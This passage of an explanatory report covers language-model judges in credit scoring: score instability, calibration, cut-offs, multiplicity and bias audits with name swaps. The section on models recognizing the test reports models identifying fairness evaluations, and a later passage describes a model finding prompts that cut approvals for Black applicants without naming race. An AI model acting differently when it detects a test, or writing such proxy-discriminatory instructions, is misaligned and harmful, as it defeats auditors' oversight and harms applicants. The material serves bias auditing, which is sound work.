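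Verdicts are most likely to change between runs in borderline cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev, which returns a probability for each verdict, five times on a set of chemistry answers. About 3% of verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Similarly, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that computational noise significantly affected single-token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affected those near 0 or 1.

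In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five models made the same choice every time the researchers repeated a request, and the fifth did so 96% of the time. Most of their probabilities still moved slightly, in one case by 0.111. These shifts can change a decision when the probability is close to the lender's approval threshold. If a lender approves only applicants with at least a 90% probability of repayment, its unstable decisions will be those near 90%, even though the model rates repayment as far more likely than default in all of them.

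### Asking several judges

A lender might try to solve these problems by asking several judges and taking the majority verdict. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. For three votes, each right with probability *p*, the model that Yang and colleagues use works out as

$$A_3 = p + p(1-p)(2p-1)\,\frac{(1-\rho)^2}{1+\rho}$$

where *A*<sub>3</sub> is the accuracy of the majority and *ρ* is the correlation between the judges' errors. If each vote is right 80% of the time and the errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the figure is 80.5%, and five votes raise it only to 80.7%.

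Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between repeated runs of the same MiniMax model, and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3. The smallest Qwen3 was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors, *r̄*, was 0.391. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is then

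$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar r} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. If all nine models refuse an applicant, this is therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be.

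Errors on mortgage files recur too. Toles and colleagues gave each model two sets of documents for the same question and answer. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second set wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. Toles and colleagues attribute this to false beliefs rather than chance. Random guessing on hard questions would also make errors cluster, but at Gemini's error rate of 23%, a coin toss on every hard question would produce a ratio of only about 3.4. Rerunning such a model would mostly repeat its mistakes.

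Letting judges debate had larger effects, but Yang and colleagues could not tell why. Pairing the smallest Qwen3 with a much stronger model raised the accuracy of the final verdict by up to 31.7 percentage points. But the software did not save the raw replies, and it recorded "A" whenever it could not parse a first verdict. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting these default "A" entries.

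### What a pinned version fixes

Some model names are aliases, which the vendor can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. Others, often with a date in the name, refer to one version, and using one of these is called pinning. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the alias "jev-latest" and did not record which version answered. A separate test on the same day identified it as 1.13.0, but a lender that did not record the version might be unable to say which one had refused Keller.

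Pinning prevents only some of the changes that can affect a score:

| Change | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The vendor points an alias to a new version | Yes |
| The software picks tokens at random | No |
| Other customers' requests change the batch | No |
| The vendor changes its hardware or serving software | No |
| The vendor retires the version | No |

Faults in the serving software can also change a model's answers while its name stays the same. Khatchadourian and Franco describe a fault that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which an error in the software that picks tokens caused random anomalies in Claude's output only at certain batch sizes. A lender can detect such changes only by testing the model's behavior.

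Retirement of model versions is a particular problem for lending because loans last so long. Suzuki, citing the policies of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that providers retire hosted versions on months' notice. Keller's loan runs for 36 months, so the version that scored her may be gone by the time the lender knows whether she has repaid it. The lender would then learn how well that version predicted repayment only after losing access to it.

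A lender that runs an open model on its own computers and keeps a copy of the weights can continue using the model after its provider retires it. The lender can also control the batching, which made Suzuki's test with eight simultaneous requests take 18% longer. It would still have to recheck the judge after replacing the hardware. When Suzuki moved Gemma 4 to a different type of processor, 30 of 650 verdicts changed even though the prompts were identical.

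## Cut-offs, rankings and calibration

Shifting every applicant's score by the same amount can change who passes a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't change the ranking. Errors that vary between applicants can change both.

### How a shift or an error changes decisions

Suppose that a lender's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 12, and that the lender accepts everyone who scores at least 60. The share it accepts is

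$$A = N\!\left(\frac{\mu + b - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *μ* is the mean, *σ* the standard deviation, *c* the cut-off and *b* the shift. *N*(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. Without a shift, the lender accepts *N*(5/12), or 66%. A shift of minus 5 reduces this to *N*(0), or 50%. Out of 10,000 applicants, about 1,600 lose their loans although every one of them keeps the same rank.

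If the lender knew about the shift, it could lower the cut-off to 55 and make the same decisions as before. Otherwise it would follow a stricter credit policy than it had chosen. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for US bank examiners, describes banks setting cut-offs to suit their appetite for risk. After an unnoticed shift, the cut-off would no longer match that appetite. The shift would not affect a lender that accepted the top two-thirds of each batch of applicants.

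Now suppose that there is no shift but that the judge's dependability, *φ*, is 0.9, so 10% of the variance in scores is error. The typical error in one applicant's score, called the standard error of measurement, is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{1-\varphi} = 12\sqrt{0.1} \approx 3.8$$

An applicant's true score, *t*, is the average over a very large number of scorings. The probability of failing on any one of them is

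$$P(\text{fail}) = N\!\left(\frac{c-t}{SE}\right)$$

An applicant with a true score of 62 fails about 30% of the time. If Maria Keller's true score were 78 and her lender's judge had the same standard error, she would miss the cut-off of 75 about 21% of the time. Ranks also become unreliable, with an applicant whose true score is 62 outscoring one whose true score is 65 in 29% of cases.

Because of this error, the lender wrongly refuses about 5% of all applicants and wrongly accepts about 4%. These mistakes nearly cancel out, so the acceptance rate is 66% instead of 67%, and a lender that watched only that rate would miss them. If the lender scored everyone twice, about 13% of applicants would get a different decision the second time. A dependability figure based on repeated runs leaves out errors from wording, layout and scale, so the real standard error may be larger.

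### Three ways to adjust a judge's scores

To calibrate a judge, a lender needs anchors, which are cases with both a judge's score and a reference score. The simplest adjustment, the mean offset, subtracts the average difference between the two. A linear adjustment also stretches or shrinks the scores:

$$s' = a + g\,s$$

With a mean offset, the slope *g* is 1. An equipercentile adjustment replaces each score with the reference score at the same percentile:

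$$s' = F_r^{-1}\big(F_s(s)\big)$$

where *F<sub>s</sub>*(*s*) is the share of anchors that the judge scored at or below *s*, and *F<sub>r</sub>* is the same function for the reference scores.

The choice of calibration method can determine who gets a loan. Suppose the judge's scores on the anchors average 60 with a standard deviation of 8, while the reference scores average 65 with a standard deviation of 12. A mean offset raises a score of 56 to 61, which passes a cut-off of 60. If the lender instead sets the slope to match the two standard deviations, *g* is 1.5 and the adjusted score is 65 − 1.5 × 4 = 59, which fails.

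Sunkavalli compared the three methods on the Portuguese essays from the audit of 12 judges. Because these experiments were not part of the plan registered before the study, they are exploratory. In each of 200 random splits, Sunkavalli fitted the adjustments on anchor essays and tested them on 400 others. The results with 100 anchors were as follows:

| Adjustment | Typical error, all judges (points out of 1,000) | False failures, Nova Lite | False passes, Nova Lite |
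|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The last two columns show shares of all essays at a pass mark of 600 for Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges. The mean offset cut its false failures from 56% to 10% but raised its false passes from 1% to 16%, leaving 26% of essays misclassified. False passes had been rare before the adjustment because the judge failed nearly every essay. At least 56% of the essays had passed according to the human marks, so passing every essay would have misclassified at most 44%.

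Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions unassisted, even after calibration. The 26% is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion because it comes from one judge, the one whose scores correlated least with the human marks. A check on English essays used one trained marker as the reference and covered more judges, but did not calibrate them. The judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays (median 66%), while a second trained marker wrongly failed 4%.

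The difference between the mean offset and the linear adjustment is too small to separate them. Sunkavalli attributes the larger error of the equipercentile method to overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the anchors. But much of it may come from stretching the judge's scores to the full spread of the human marks, whose standard deviation was about 180 points. If a judge's correlation with those marks is 0.5, matching their spread gives a typical error of

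$$180\sqrt{2(1-0.5)} = 180$$

while the slope that minimizes the error gives

$$180\sqrt{1-0.5^2} \approx 156$$

These figures are close to the 178 and 154 that Sunkavalli found. But matching the whole distribution has the advantage that about the right number of essays pass, so the two kinds of mistake balance at 14% each. A lender might tolerate a larger typical error to keep its acceptance rate steady.

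*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) gives a different argument for matching percentiles. It treats a judge's scores as ordinal, meaning they rank cases but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Its method updates the percentiles as new scores arrive.

#### How many anchors a lender needs

In Sunkavalli's tests, ten anchors reduced the typical error from 191 to 167 points, and 100 anchors reduced it only to 160. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found rescaling unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors, because the plausible range for the effect of rescaling included no improvement. The results may differ because many of Sunkavalli's judges were so harsh that even a rough offset helped, whereas *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* estimated a slope as well as an offset.

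More anchors allow more flexible methods. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution. With 100 anchors, the linear method reproduced the reference distribution better, and the two methods had about the same error per case. With 1,500 anchors, the neural network was better on every measure. The paper recommends starting with the linear method for any new rubric.

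*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) provides a fixed set of 32 anchor conversations, selected rather than drawn at random. It recommends running every new judge on them, then adjusting the judge's scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the human scores.

A lender would need to recalibrate its language-model judge after changing the prompt. When Sunkavalli asked model judges for one overall mark instead of five partial marks on the same essays, some judges' severity shifted by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks.

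#### Why averaging doesn't correct a score

Averaging several runs is cheaper than collecting anchors, but it removes only the error that varies between runs. For *k* runs, the typical error *E* is given by

$$E^2 = b^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k}$$

where *b* is the judge's severity, *σ<sub>d</sub>* is the spread of its steady misjudgments of particular files, and *σ*<sub>run</sub> is the spread between runs. Suppose that these are −5, 3 and 4 points. One run has a typical error of 7.1, and the average of ten has 6.0. Calibrating a single run reduces the error to 5.0, and calibrating the average of ten reduces it to 3.3.

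Averaging runs can even harm an applicant if the judge is too harsh. With a judge that scores five points too low, an applicant with a true score of 63 should pass a cut-off of 60 but gets 58 on average. If all the remaining error comes from variation between runs, a single run clears the cut-off about 30% of the time, but an average of ten runs clears it only 5% of the time, because averaging reduces the variation without removing the bias.

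### Detecting a new version with 20 essays

Sunkavalli also tested how many anchors are needed to detect a change of version. Both versions score the same *m* essays, and the test compares the average difference, *d̄*, with its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{m}}$$

Here *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the differences. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of comparisons between runs of the same version. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. On a scale of 0 to 100, that change would be about two points, which could matter to a lender with many applicants near its cut-off.

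Monitoring agreement with human marks worked less well, detecting the largest shift, 133 points, only 77% of the time with 20 essays.

Calibrating the new version on 100 anchors removed the 133-point shift on average. In 95% of trials, the remaining error was within 13 points. For the invented lender with a mean score of 65, the equivalent error would be 1.3 points, enough to move its acceptance rate by about four percentage points in either direction.

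### What could serve as an anchor in lending

Monitoring is easy to apply to lending because rescoring a fixed set of files doesn't require reference scores. Rescoring shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether either version scored the files correctly.

To find that out, the lender needs a reference. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) mentions two substitutes for missing repayment records, credit bureau scores and the applicant's record on a previous loan. These and the other main candidates all have drawbacks:

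| Possible anchor | Available | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters' scores | Within days | Includes their inconsistencies and prejudices |
| Scorecard or credit bureau score | At once | Treats anything the older score misses as an error by the judge |
| Record on a previous loan | At once, for some applicants | The loan or the borrower's circumstances may have been different |
| Repayment of finished loans | At once | Covers only people the lender accepted, in past economic conditions |
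| Repayment of loans approved at random | After months or years | The lender loses money on bad loans |

Using finished loans avoids the long wait, because a new version of the judge can score the original applications immediately. But a loan's outcome gives less information than an essay's mark out of 1,000, since the borrower either repaid or did not. If 10% of borrowers with a given score default, a sample of 100 such loans gives a default rate with a standard error of three percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 5% or 15%. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 1,000 loans. The 100 anchors that were enough to calibrate an essay judge would therefore be too few here.

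Data on more finished loans does not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data on this problem from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. Besides its normal lending, Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved in the usual way. At the usual rate, the random group would have contained about 530 fewer bad loans, which gives some idea of what such a sample costs a lender.

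Kozodoi and colleagues used the random group to check other ways of testing a scorecard. They compared estimates of the scorecard's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad risk as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scorecard has an AUC of 1. Estimates based only on accepted applicants typically missed the true AUC by 0.123, a large error on this scale. Their own method includes refused applicants by drawing outcomes for them at random from estimated default probabilities, which can come from the existing scorecard. Its estimates typically missed by 0.011.

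Reject inference, which means guessing the outcomes of refused applicants to train a better scorecard, helped less. The best method tested raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, while treating every refused applicant as a bad risk lowered it to 0.668. These results concern scorecards, but a language-model judge tested only on accepted borrowers would also lack evidence about refused applicants.

Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, shows that even unlimited data on accepted cases cannot close this gap without an assumption about the hidden ones. The proposed assumption limits how far the odds of default among refused applicants can differ from the odds among accepted applicants with the same recorded facts. If *p* is the default rate among those accepted and the odds can differ by at most a factor of Γ, the default rate among those refused lies between

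$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}$$

Suppose a lender accepted 60% of a group of similar applicants and 10% of those accepted defaulted. With a Γ of 2, between 5.3% and 18.2% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, which puts the rate for the whole group between 8.1% and 13.3%. Collecting more accepted loans would not narrow that range. The lender cannot estimate Γ from the data either, so it has to justify its choice on other grounds.

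Learning some of the hidden outcomes narrows the range, particularly if the lender chooses cases well. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then recovered about 16% of them, prioritizing those that would most reduce the uncertainty about large prediction errors. This removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty, compared with 16% when the choice was random. A lender could similarly look for repayment records of refused applicants who later borrowed elsewhere, but someone who never got a loan has no outcome to recover. To learn about such applicants, the lender could approve a small random share of those just below the cut-off, where losses should be lower than in a random sample of everyone.

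### Equally accurate models that refuse different people

Even perfect repayment records might not identify one best judge, because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found that, across eight datasets, models whose accuracy was within 1% of the best gave conflicting predictions for between 4% and 53% of people.

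Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, found the same thing in language models given credit data. They trained 40 versions of T0, an older open model, on at most a few hundred German loan files, changing only the random seed, which determines the computer's random choices. The versions were about equally accurate, at 71% to 72%, but they gave conflicting predictions for 17% to 23% of applicants. Any two versions disagreed on average about only 6% to 7% of applicants, so many more predictions depended on the choice among all 40 versions than on replacing one version with another.

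These models were weak. Approving everyone would be about as accurate, because 70% of applicants in the full German dataset are good risks. Equally accurate models have less room to disagree when they make fewer mistakes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that the number of equally good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap. In its reoffending data, the problem may be far less severe than worst-case estimates suggest.

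Refusing an applicant who falls among the conflicting cases is hard to defend. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability". *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that if an equally accurate model would approve a loan, the bank has to explain why it needed the one that refused it. A lender could justify using one model for everyone on the grounds that it has to choose some model and any choice will disappoint somebody, but this gives the refused applicant no reason based on the file.

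Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose measuring the problem for each person with a conflict ratio:

$$c(x) = \frac{\min(n_{\text{accept}},\, n_{\text{refuse}})}{n_{\text{accept}} + n_{\text{refuse}}}$$

If 28 of 40 comparable models accept Keller and 12 refuse her, her ratio is 0.3. The ratio reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the models split evenly. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that a person take part in the decision when the ratio is high.

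The result depends on which models count as comparable. In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best, which probably increases conflict between predictions. The method doesn't need a huge number of models. On data about reoffending, 500 decision trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, and a complete search of more than two million found conflicting predictions for 52%.

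A lender that uses a vendor's model usually can't retrain it hundreds of times. It could instead compare several prompts, output scales and models that perform equally well on old loans. A low conflict ratio would not prove that a decision was right, because different language models often make the same mistakes.

### A referral band around the cut-off

Credit scoring already has a way to deal with doubtful cases. The Open Risk Manual's *Referral Bands* defines a referral band as a range of scores for which the lender does not decide automatically but gives the case further consideration, usually by a person. For the invented lender with a cut-off of 60 and a standard error of 3.8, the width of the band would have these effects:

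| Scores referred to a person | Share of applicants referred | Wrong automatic decisions, as a share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% |
| 56.2 to 63.8 | 23% | 2% |
| 53.8 to 66.2 | 37% | 0.5% |

With the wider band, an applicant whose true score is 60 or more has at most a 5% chance of an automatic refusal, but people have to review more than a third of the files. If all the error comes from variation between runs, averaging the scores from ten runs narrows this band to between 58 and 62, which covers about 12% of applicants. The lender has to calibrate the judge first to avoid centering the band on the wrong scores.

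A band around the cut-off catches most of the decisions that change between runs, because these cluster near the cut-off, as they did in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. But it may miss disagreements between models. On hospital data, Hamman and colleagues classed 20% of predictions as confident but unstable. Their test makes small changes to the numbers that represent a file inside the model and checks how much the model's confidence varies. A lender could run this test on an open model, or refer applicants with a high conflict ratio even if their scores are far from the cut-off.

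Referral improves decisions only if the reviewer adds an independent judgment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a way to test this in college admissions by randomly showing reviewers a score from one of two equally accurate models and comparing their decisions. If a lender ran the same test and its reviewers accepted more applicants when shown the more favorable score, the arbitrary choice of model would still be affecting the outcome.

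Reviewers also need written criteria. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that a subjective second review without clear, consistently applied guidelines may produce unlawful disparities. A lender that refers a third of its applicants for review without such guidelines would replace a measurable error with an unmeasured one.

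## Equal treatment of protected groups

If a judge takes five points off every score, some groups lose a larger share of their loans than others because more of their applicants are just above the cut-off. A protected group is one that the law shields from discrimination on a trait such as race, sex or age. For each protected group, a lender has to check both whether equally good applicants get equal scores and how many applicants it accepts, since a judge can pass either check and fail the other.

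### Four measures

For two groups, A and B, statistical parity holds if the lender accepts the same share of each:

$$P(\text{accept}\mid B) = P(\text{accept}\mid A)$$

The disparate-impact ratio divides the lower acceptance rate by the higher one:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{accept}\mid B)}{P(\text{accept}\mid A)}$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in the United States, a ratio of acceptance rates below 0.8 is a warning sign. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from France's banking and insurance supervisor, find no scientific basis for this threshold and warn that it can mislead when acceptance rates are very high or very low. For example, American mortgage figures for 2023, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, show that lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for ordinary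 home-purchase loans. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.89, which is above the threshold, although lenders refused Black applicants nearly three times as often.

Equal opportunity counts only the people who would repay:

$$P(\text{accept}\mid \text{repays}, B) = P(\text{accept}\mid \text{repays}, A)$$

It is closer to what most people mean by fair lending, but it is harder to measure because a lender rarely learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

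Differential functioning, an idea from educational testing, concerns the score and not the decision. A judge functions differently for two groups if applicants of equal merit *t* get different average scores:

$$D(t) = E[s\mid t, B] - E[s\mid t, A] \neq 0$$

If *D* is −4 at Maria Keller's level of merit, an equally good applicant from group B would average 74, compared with Keller's 78, and would miss the cut-off of 75. To measure *D*, a lender needs a record of merit that is free of the prejudices underwriters' scores may contain.

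These measures can conflict. Chhun and colleagues imagine 100 applicants from each group, of whom 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. A bank could equalize acceptance rates, error rates or the reliability of its decisions, with these results:

| What the bank equalizes | Accepted (A, B) | Good payers accepted (A, B) | Accepted borrowers who repay (A, B) | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
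| Acceptance rates | 60, 60 | 75%, 100% | 100%, 83% | 1.00 |
| Error rates | 74, 50 | 90%, 90% | 97%, 90% | 0.68 |
| Reliability | 80, 40 | 95%, 76% | 95%, 95% | 0.50 |

Under the first policy, the lender refuses 20 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 10 in group B who will not. (The paper gives 80% in one place for group B's good payers under this policy, but its own counts give 100%.) Under the third policy, the lender refuses 12 good payers in group B and 4 in group A. A more accurate model would not remove the conflict, because when repayment rates differ between groups, an imperfect model that is any better than chance can fully equalize only one of the three measures.

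### The same shift for everyone

Now suppose that a judge has no differential functioning at all. Group A's scores average 68 and group B's average 62, both with a standard deviation of 12 and a normal distribution. With a cut-off of 60, the disparate-impact ratio is

$$R = \frac{N\!\left(\frac{62-60}{12}\right)}{N\!\left(\frac{68-60}{12}\right)} = \frac{0.566}{0.748} \approx 0.76$$

If a new version of the model scores everyone five points lower, the ratio becomes

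$$R = \frac{N\!\left(\frac{57-60}{12}\right)}{N\!\left(\frac{63-60}{12}\right)} = \frac{0.401}{0.599} \approx 0.67$$

The new version has treated every applicant identically, yet group A has lost a fifth of its acceptances and group B has lost 29%. A version five points more lenient would have produced a ratio of 0.84 and passed the four-fifths rule, so whether this lender passes depends only on the judge's severity.

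Whether the gap between the groups widens or narrows also depends on what the lender counts. The lender refused group B 1.72 times as often as group A before the shift and 1.49 times as often afterwards, so it would report a narrower gap if it compared refusals.

Taking two points off group B alone would also have lowered the ratio to 0.67, so an auditor who saw only that figure could not tell whether the judge was too harsh on everybody or only on group B. If the judge is too harsh on everybody, calibration corrects this and brings the ratio back to 0.76. A two-point penalty on group B alone is differential functioning, and applying the same correction to everybody would not remove it.

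### Changing only the name

Researchers can test for differential functioning without measuring applicants' merit. They score the same file under different names, so any consistent difference in scores must come from the name. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious job applications.

In the first prominent mortgage experiment, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 applications based on 1,000 real ones, stating the applicant's race outright and varying race and credit score. The model recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants, especially when their credit scores were low. Telling it to make unbiased decisions removed almost all of the difference. A 2025 version, *Measuring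 and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, found similar gaps in several generations of models, including when only a name and location signaled race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) also stated race outright in simulated mortgage files, and found larger differences than those recorded in past lending.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies have not consistently found gaps in the same direction. The 18 models Chupilkin tested gave their lowest credit ratings to white men without degrees. The remedy has not proved reliable, since Agarwal and colleagues found that similar instructions widened some gaps.

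#### A test in three fields

One possible reason for such conflicting results is the form of the question. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking appeals side by side. In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

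The experiment used 12 invented files in each field, and each file appeared under 40 different names. The names suggested men and women who were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) rated each file from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked files in sets of four. Including follow-up experiments, the models received 40,726 requests.

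Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test before collecting any data. It checked whether the result for Black applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking, and it did not reverse. They had also planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of field, group and type of question. About two of these would look significant by chance alone, so they corrected for the number of tests, and none remained significant.

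A null result means little if the test could not have detected a real bias. To check this, the researchers added artificial penalties to the triage rankings. They estimated a penalty of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish penalties of 0.10 or less from zero.

The lending ratings favored Black applicants by 0.045 points on the five-point scale. This is equivalent to about one point on a scale of 0 to 100, or a third of Keller's margin above the cut-off. The difference was not statistically significant after the correction, but the ratings were precise enough to rule out an advantage as large as the 0.09 points in the charity benchmark.

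The lending rankings were less precise. The charity benchmark's largest ranking penalty was 0.067 places, against Asian applicants, equivalent to one applicant in 15 dropping a place. The smallest penalty that the lending rankings could reliably detect was 0.132 places, about twice as large. The study therefore did not find a penalty of 0.067 places in lending, but could not rule one out. Vohra and Ravikiran later added enough hiring rankings to rule one out in hiring, but did not do the same for lending. They also report a detection limit for yes-or-no decisions in hiring but not in lending. The study is therefore less informative for lenders that rank applicants than for those that rate them.

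The order of the files affected rankings about as much as the applicants' names did. An applicant listed first of four gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049 standard deviations, but we cannot be certain from these data which effect is larger. A lender can remove the order effect by shuffling the files repeatedly and averaging the results, or by scoring applicants one at a time.

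#### Models that recognize the test

In the most obvious version of the ranking test, the four files differed only in names suggesting four races. The models ranked them equal every time. They also ranked files equal when the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race in particular.

The models also recognized the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. The models always chose a test of fairness or demographic bias from a list of possible purposes, and they described the request that way 89% of the time when answering in their own words. They were just as likely to identify a test when the files differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the study could not separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of reading four otherwise identical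 files.

To disguise the test, the researchers combined files of different quality and rotated the names among them, so that every group had the strong and weak files equally often. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they identified a fairness test only 2% of the time. When they chose from a list of purposes, they still picked it 70% of the time, but the list evidently suggested the answer, because they also picked it for 74% of sets with no racial contrast. For single files, the models never mentioned a fairness test unprompted, which is reassuring for a lender that scores applicants one by one.

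Such rotation has to be exact. In one follow-up on hiring, after a change of wording, applications with Black names scored 0.32 standard deviations lower than those with white names because a scheduling error had put Black names on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. A lender could make the same mistake with any unbalanced sample of files.

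### Equal decisions from unequal calculations

A model can give equal answers while still distinguishing between groups in its internal calculations. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined this in a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave three open models pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans, and the approval rates were practically the same for both groups.

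The researchers then examined the numbers that represent an application at each layer, or successive stage, of the model's calculation. The average difference in these numbers between applications with white names and those with Black names grew through most of the layers. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to the calculation for approved applicants with white names. In one model, this turned nearly all of those approvals into refusals. Doing the reverse to refused applicants with Black names had little effect. In the second model, approvals were easier to overturn for applicants with Black names than for those with white names. In the third, the intervention mostly made the output incoherent.

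Differences between two sets of names from the same race had much less effect, so the models were not just reacting to unfamiliar words. But the researchers magnified the signal far beyond its size in any real application. The experiment shows that the models hold information about race in a form that could change a decision, but there was no sign that they used it in their ordinary decisions.

The prompt poses a more practical danger. The researchers had another model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black applicants without mentioning race, and it found some. The two that produced the largest gaps told the underwriting model to consider the applicant's name together with the location. Others told it only to consider whether an applicant resembled the lender's successful past borrowers, and these produced smaller gaps. A lender could write a rubric like that without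 intending to discriminate, so it would need to repeat a name test after changing its rubric, even if the model stayed the same.

### Gender in insurance claims

Insurance has less evidence of this kind, and the largest recent study concerns claims by existing customers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues gave six models photographs and details of 1,388 damaged vehicles in July 2026. They varied the claimant's gender (male, female, non-binary or not specified), whether the claim included a name, and whether it included a written account of the accident. This made 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations across the six models. A consultancy hosts the paper, but the researchers are academics in Sydney and Montreal.

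With both the name and the account included, no model treated men and women significantly differently. Across all versions, nine of the 432 comparisons of payments, eligibility and severity of damage were significant after correction. Seven of the nine came from GPT-4o, an old model. When claims had a name but no account, it awarded women an average of $288 less than claimants whose gender was not specified, and $128 less than men. Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Claude Sonnet showed no significant differences.

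Eight of the nine differences involved the non-binary or not-specified entries, so a test of only men and women would have missed them. Huang and colleagues conclude that insurers should test every value their forms allow. But the researchers paired each gender entry with only one name, such as Taylor for unspecified gender and Mary for women. When they removed the names, GPT-4o's preference for unspecified gender was no longer significant. The model may have been responding to "Taylor" rather than the gender field, and testing several names for each entry would have helped to separate the two effects.

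An insurer still has reason to test its own prompt, because five of the nine differences appeared when the claim had a name but no account of the accident. This can easily happen when a customer submits only a form and a photograph. The results do not show how the same models would treat people applying for a policy.

### What a name swap leaves out

A name swap keeps the rest of the file constant, but real groups differ in more than their names. Let *f*(*x*, *n*) be the score of a file with contents *x* and name *n*, where *a* and *b* are names typical of groups A and B. The difference between the groups' average scores is then

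$$\bar s_A - \bar s_B = E_A\big[f(x,a) - f(x,b)\big] + \Big(E_A\big[f(x,b)\big] - E_B\big[f(x,b)\big]\Big)$$

where *E<sub>A</sub>* and *E<sub>B</sub>* are averages over the files of each group. A name swap estimates the first term. The second contains everything that comes through income, address, job history and writing. In the example with means of 68 and 62, the judge could ignore names completely and the whole six-point difference would remain.

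Some of that difference may be justified. Income affects whether a borrower can repay, and it also differs between groups. Other facts matter mostly as proxies, or stand-ins, for a protected trait. Chhun and colleagues give postcode, type of telephone and spending habits as examples. They consider leaving the trait itself out of the data a largely obsolete safeguard, because modern models can reconstruct it from the rest. A lender cannot simply delete everything that correlates with a protected trait, because many proxies are also relevant to the decision. A postcode, for example, can indicate the value of a house as well as the likely race of its owner.

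#### Address

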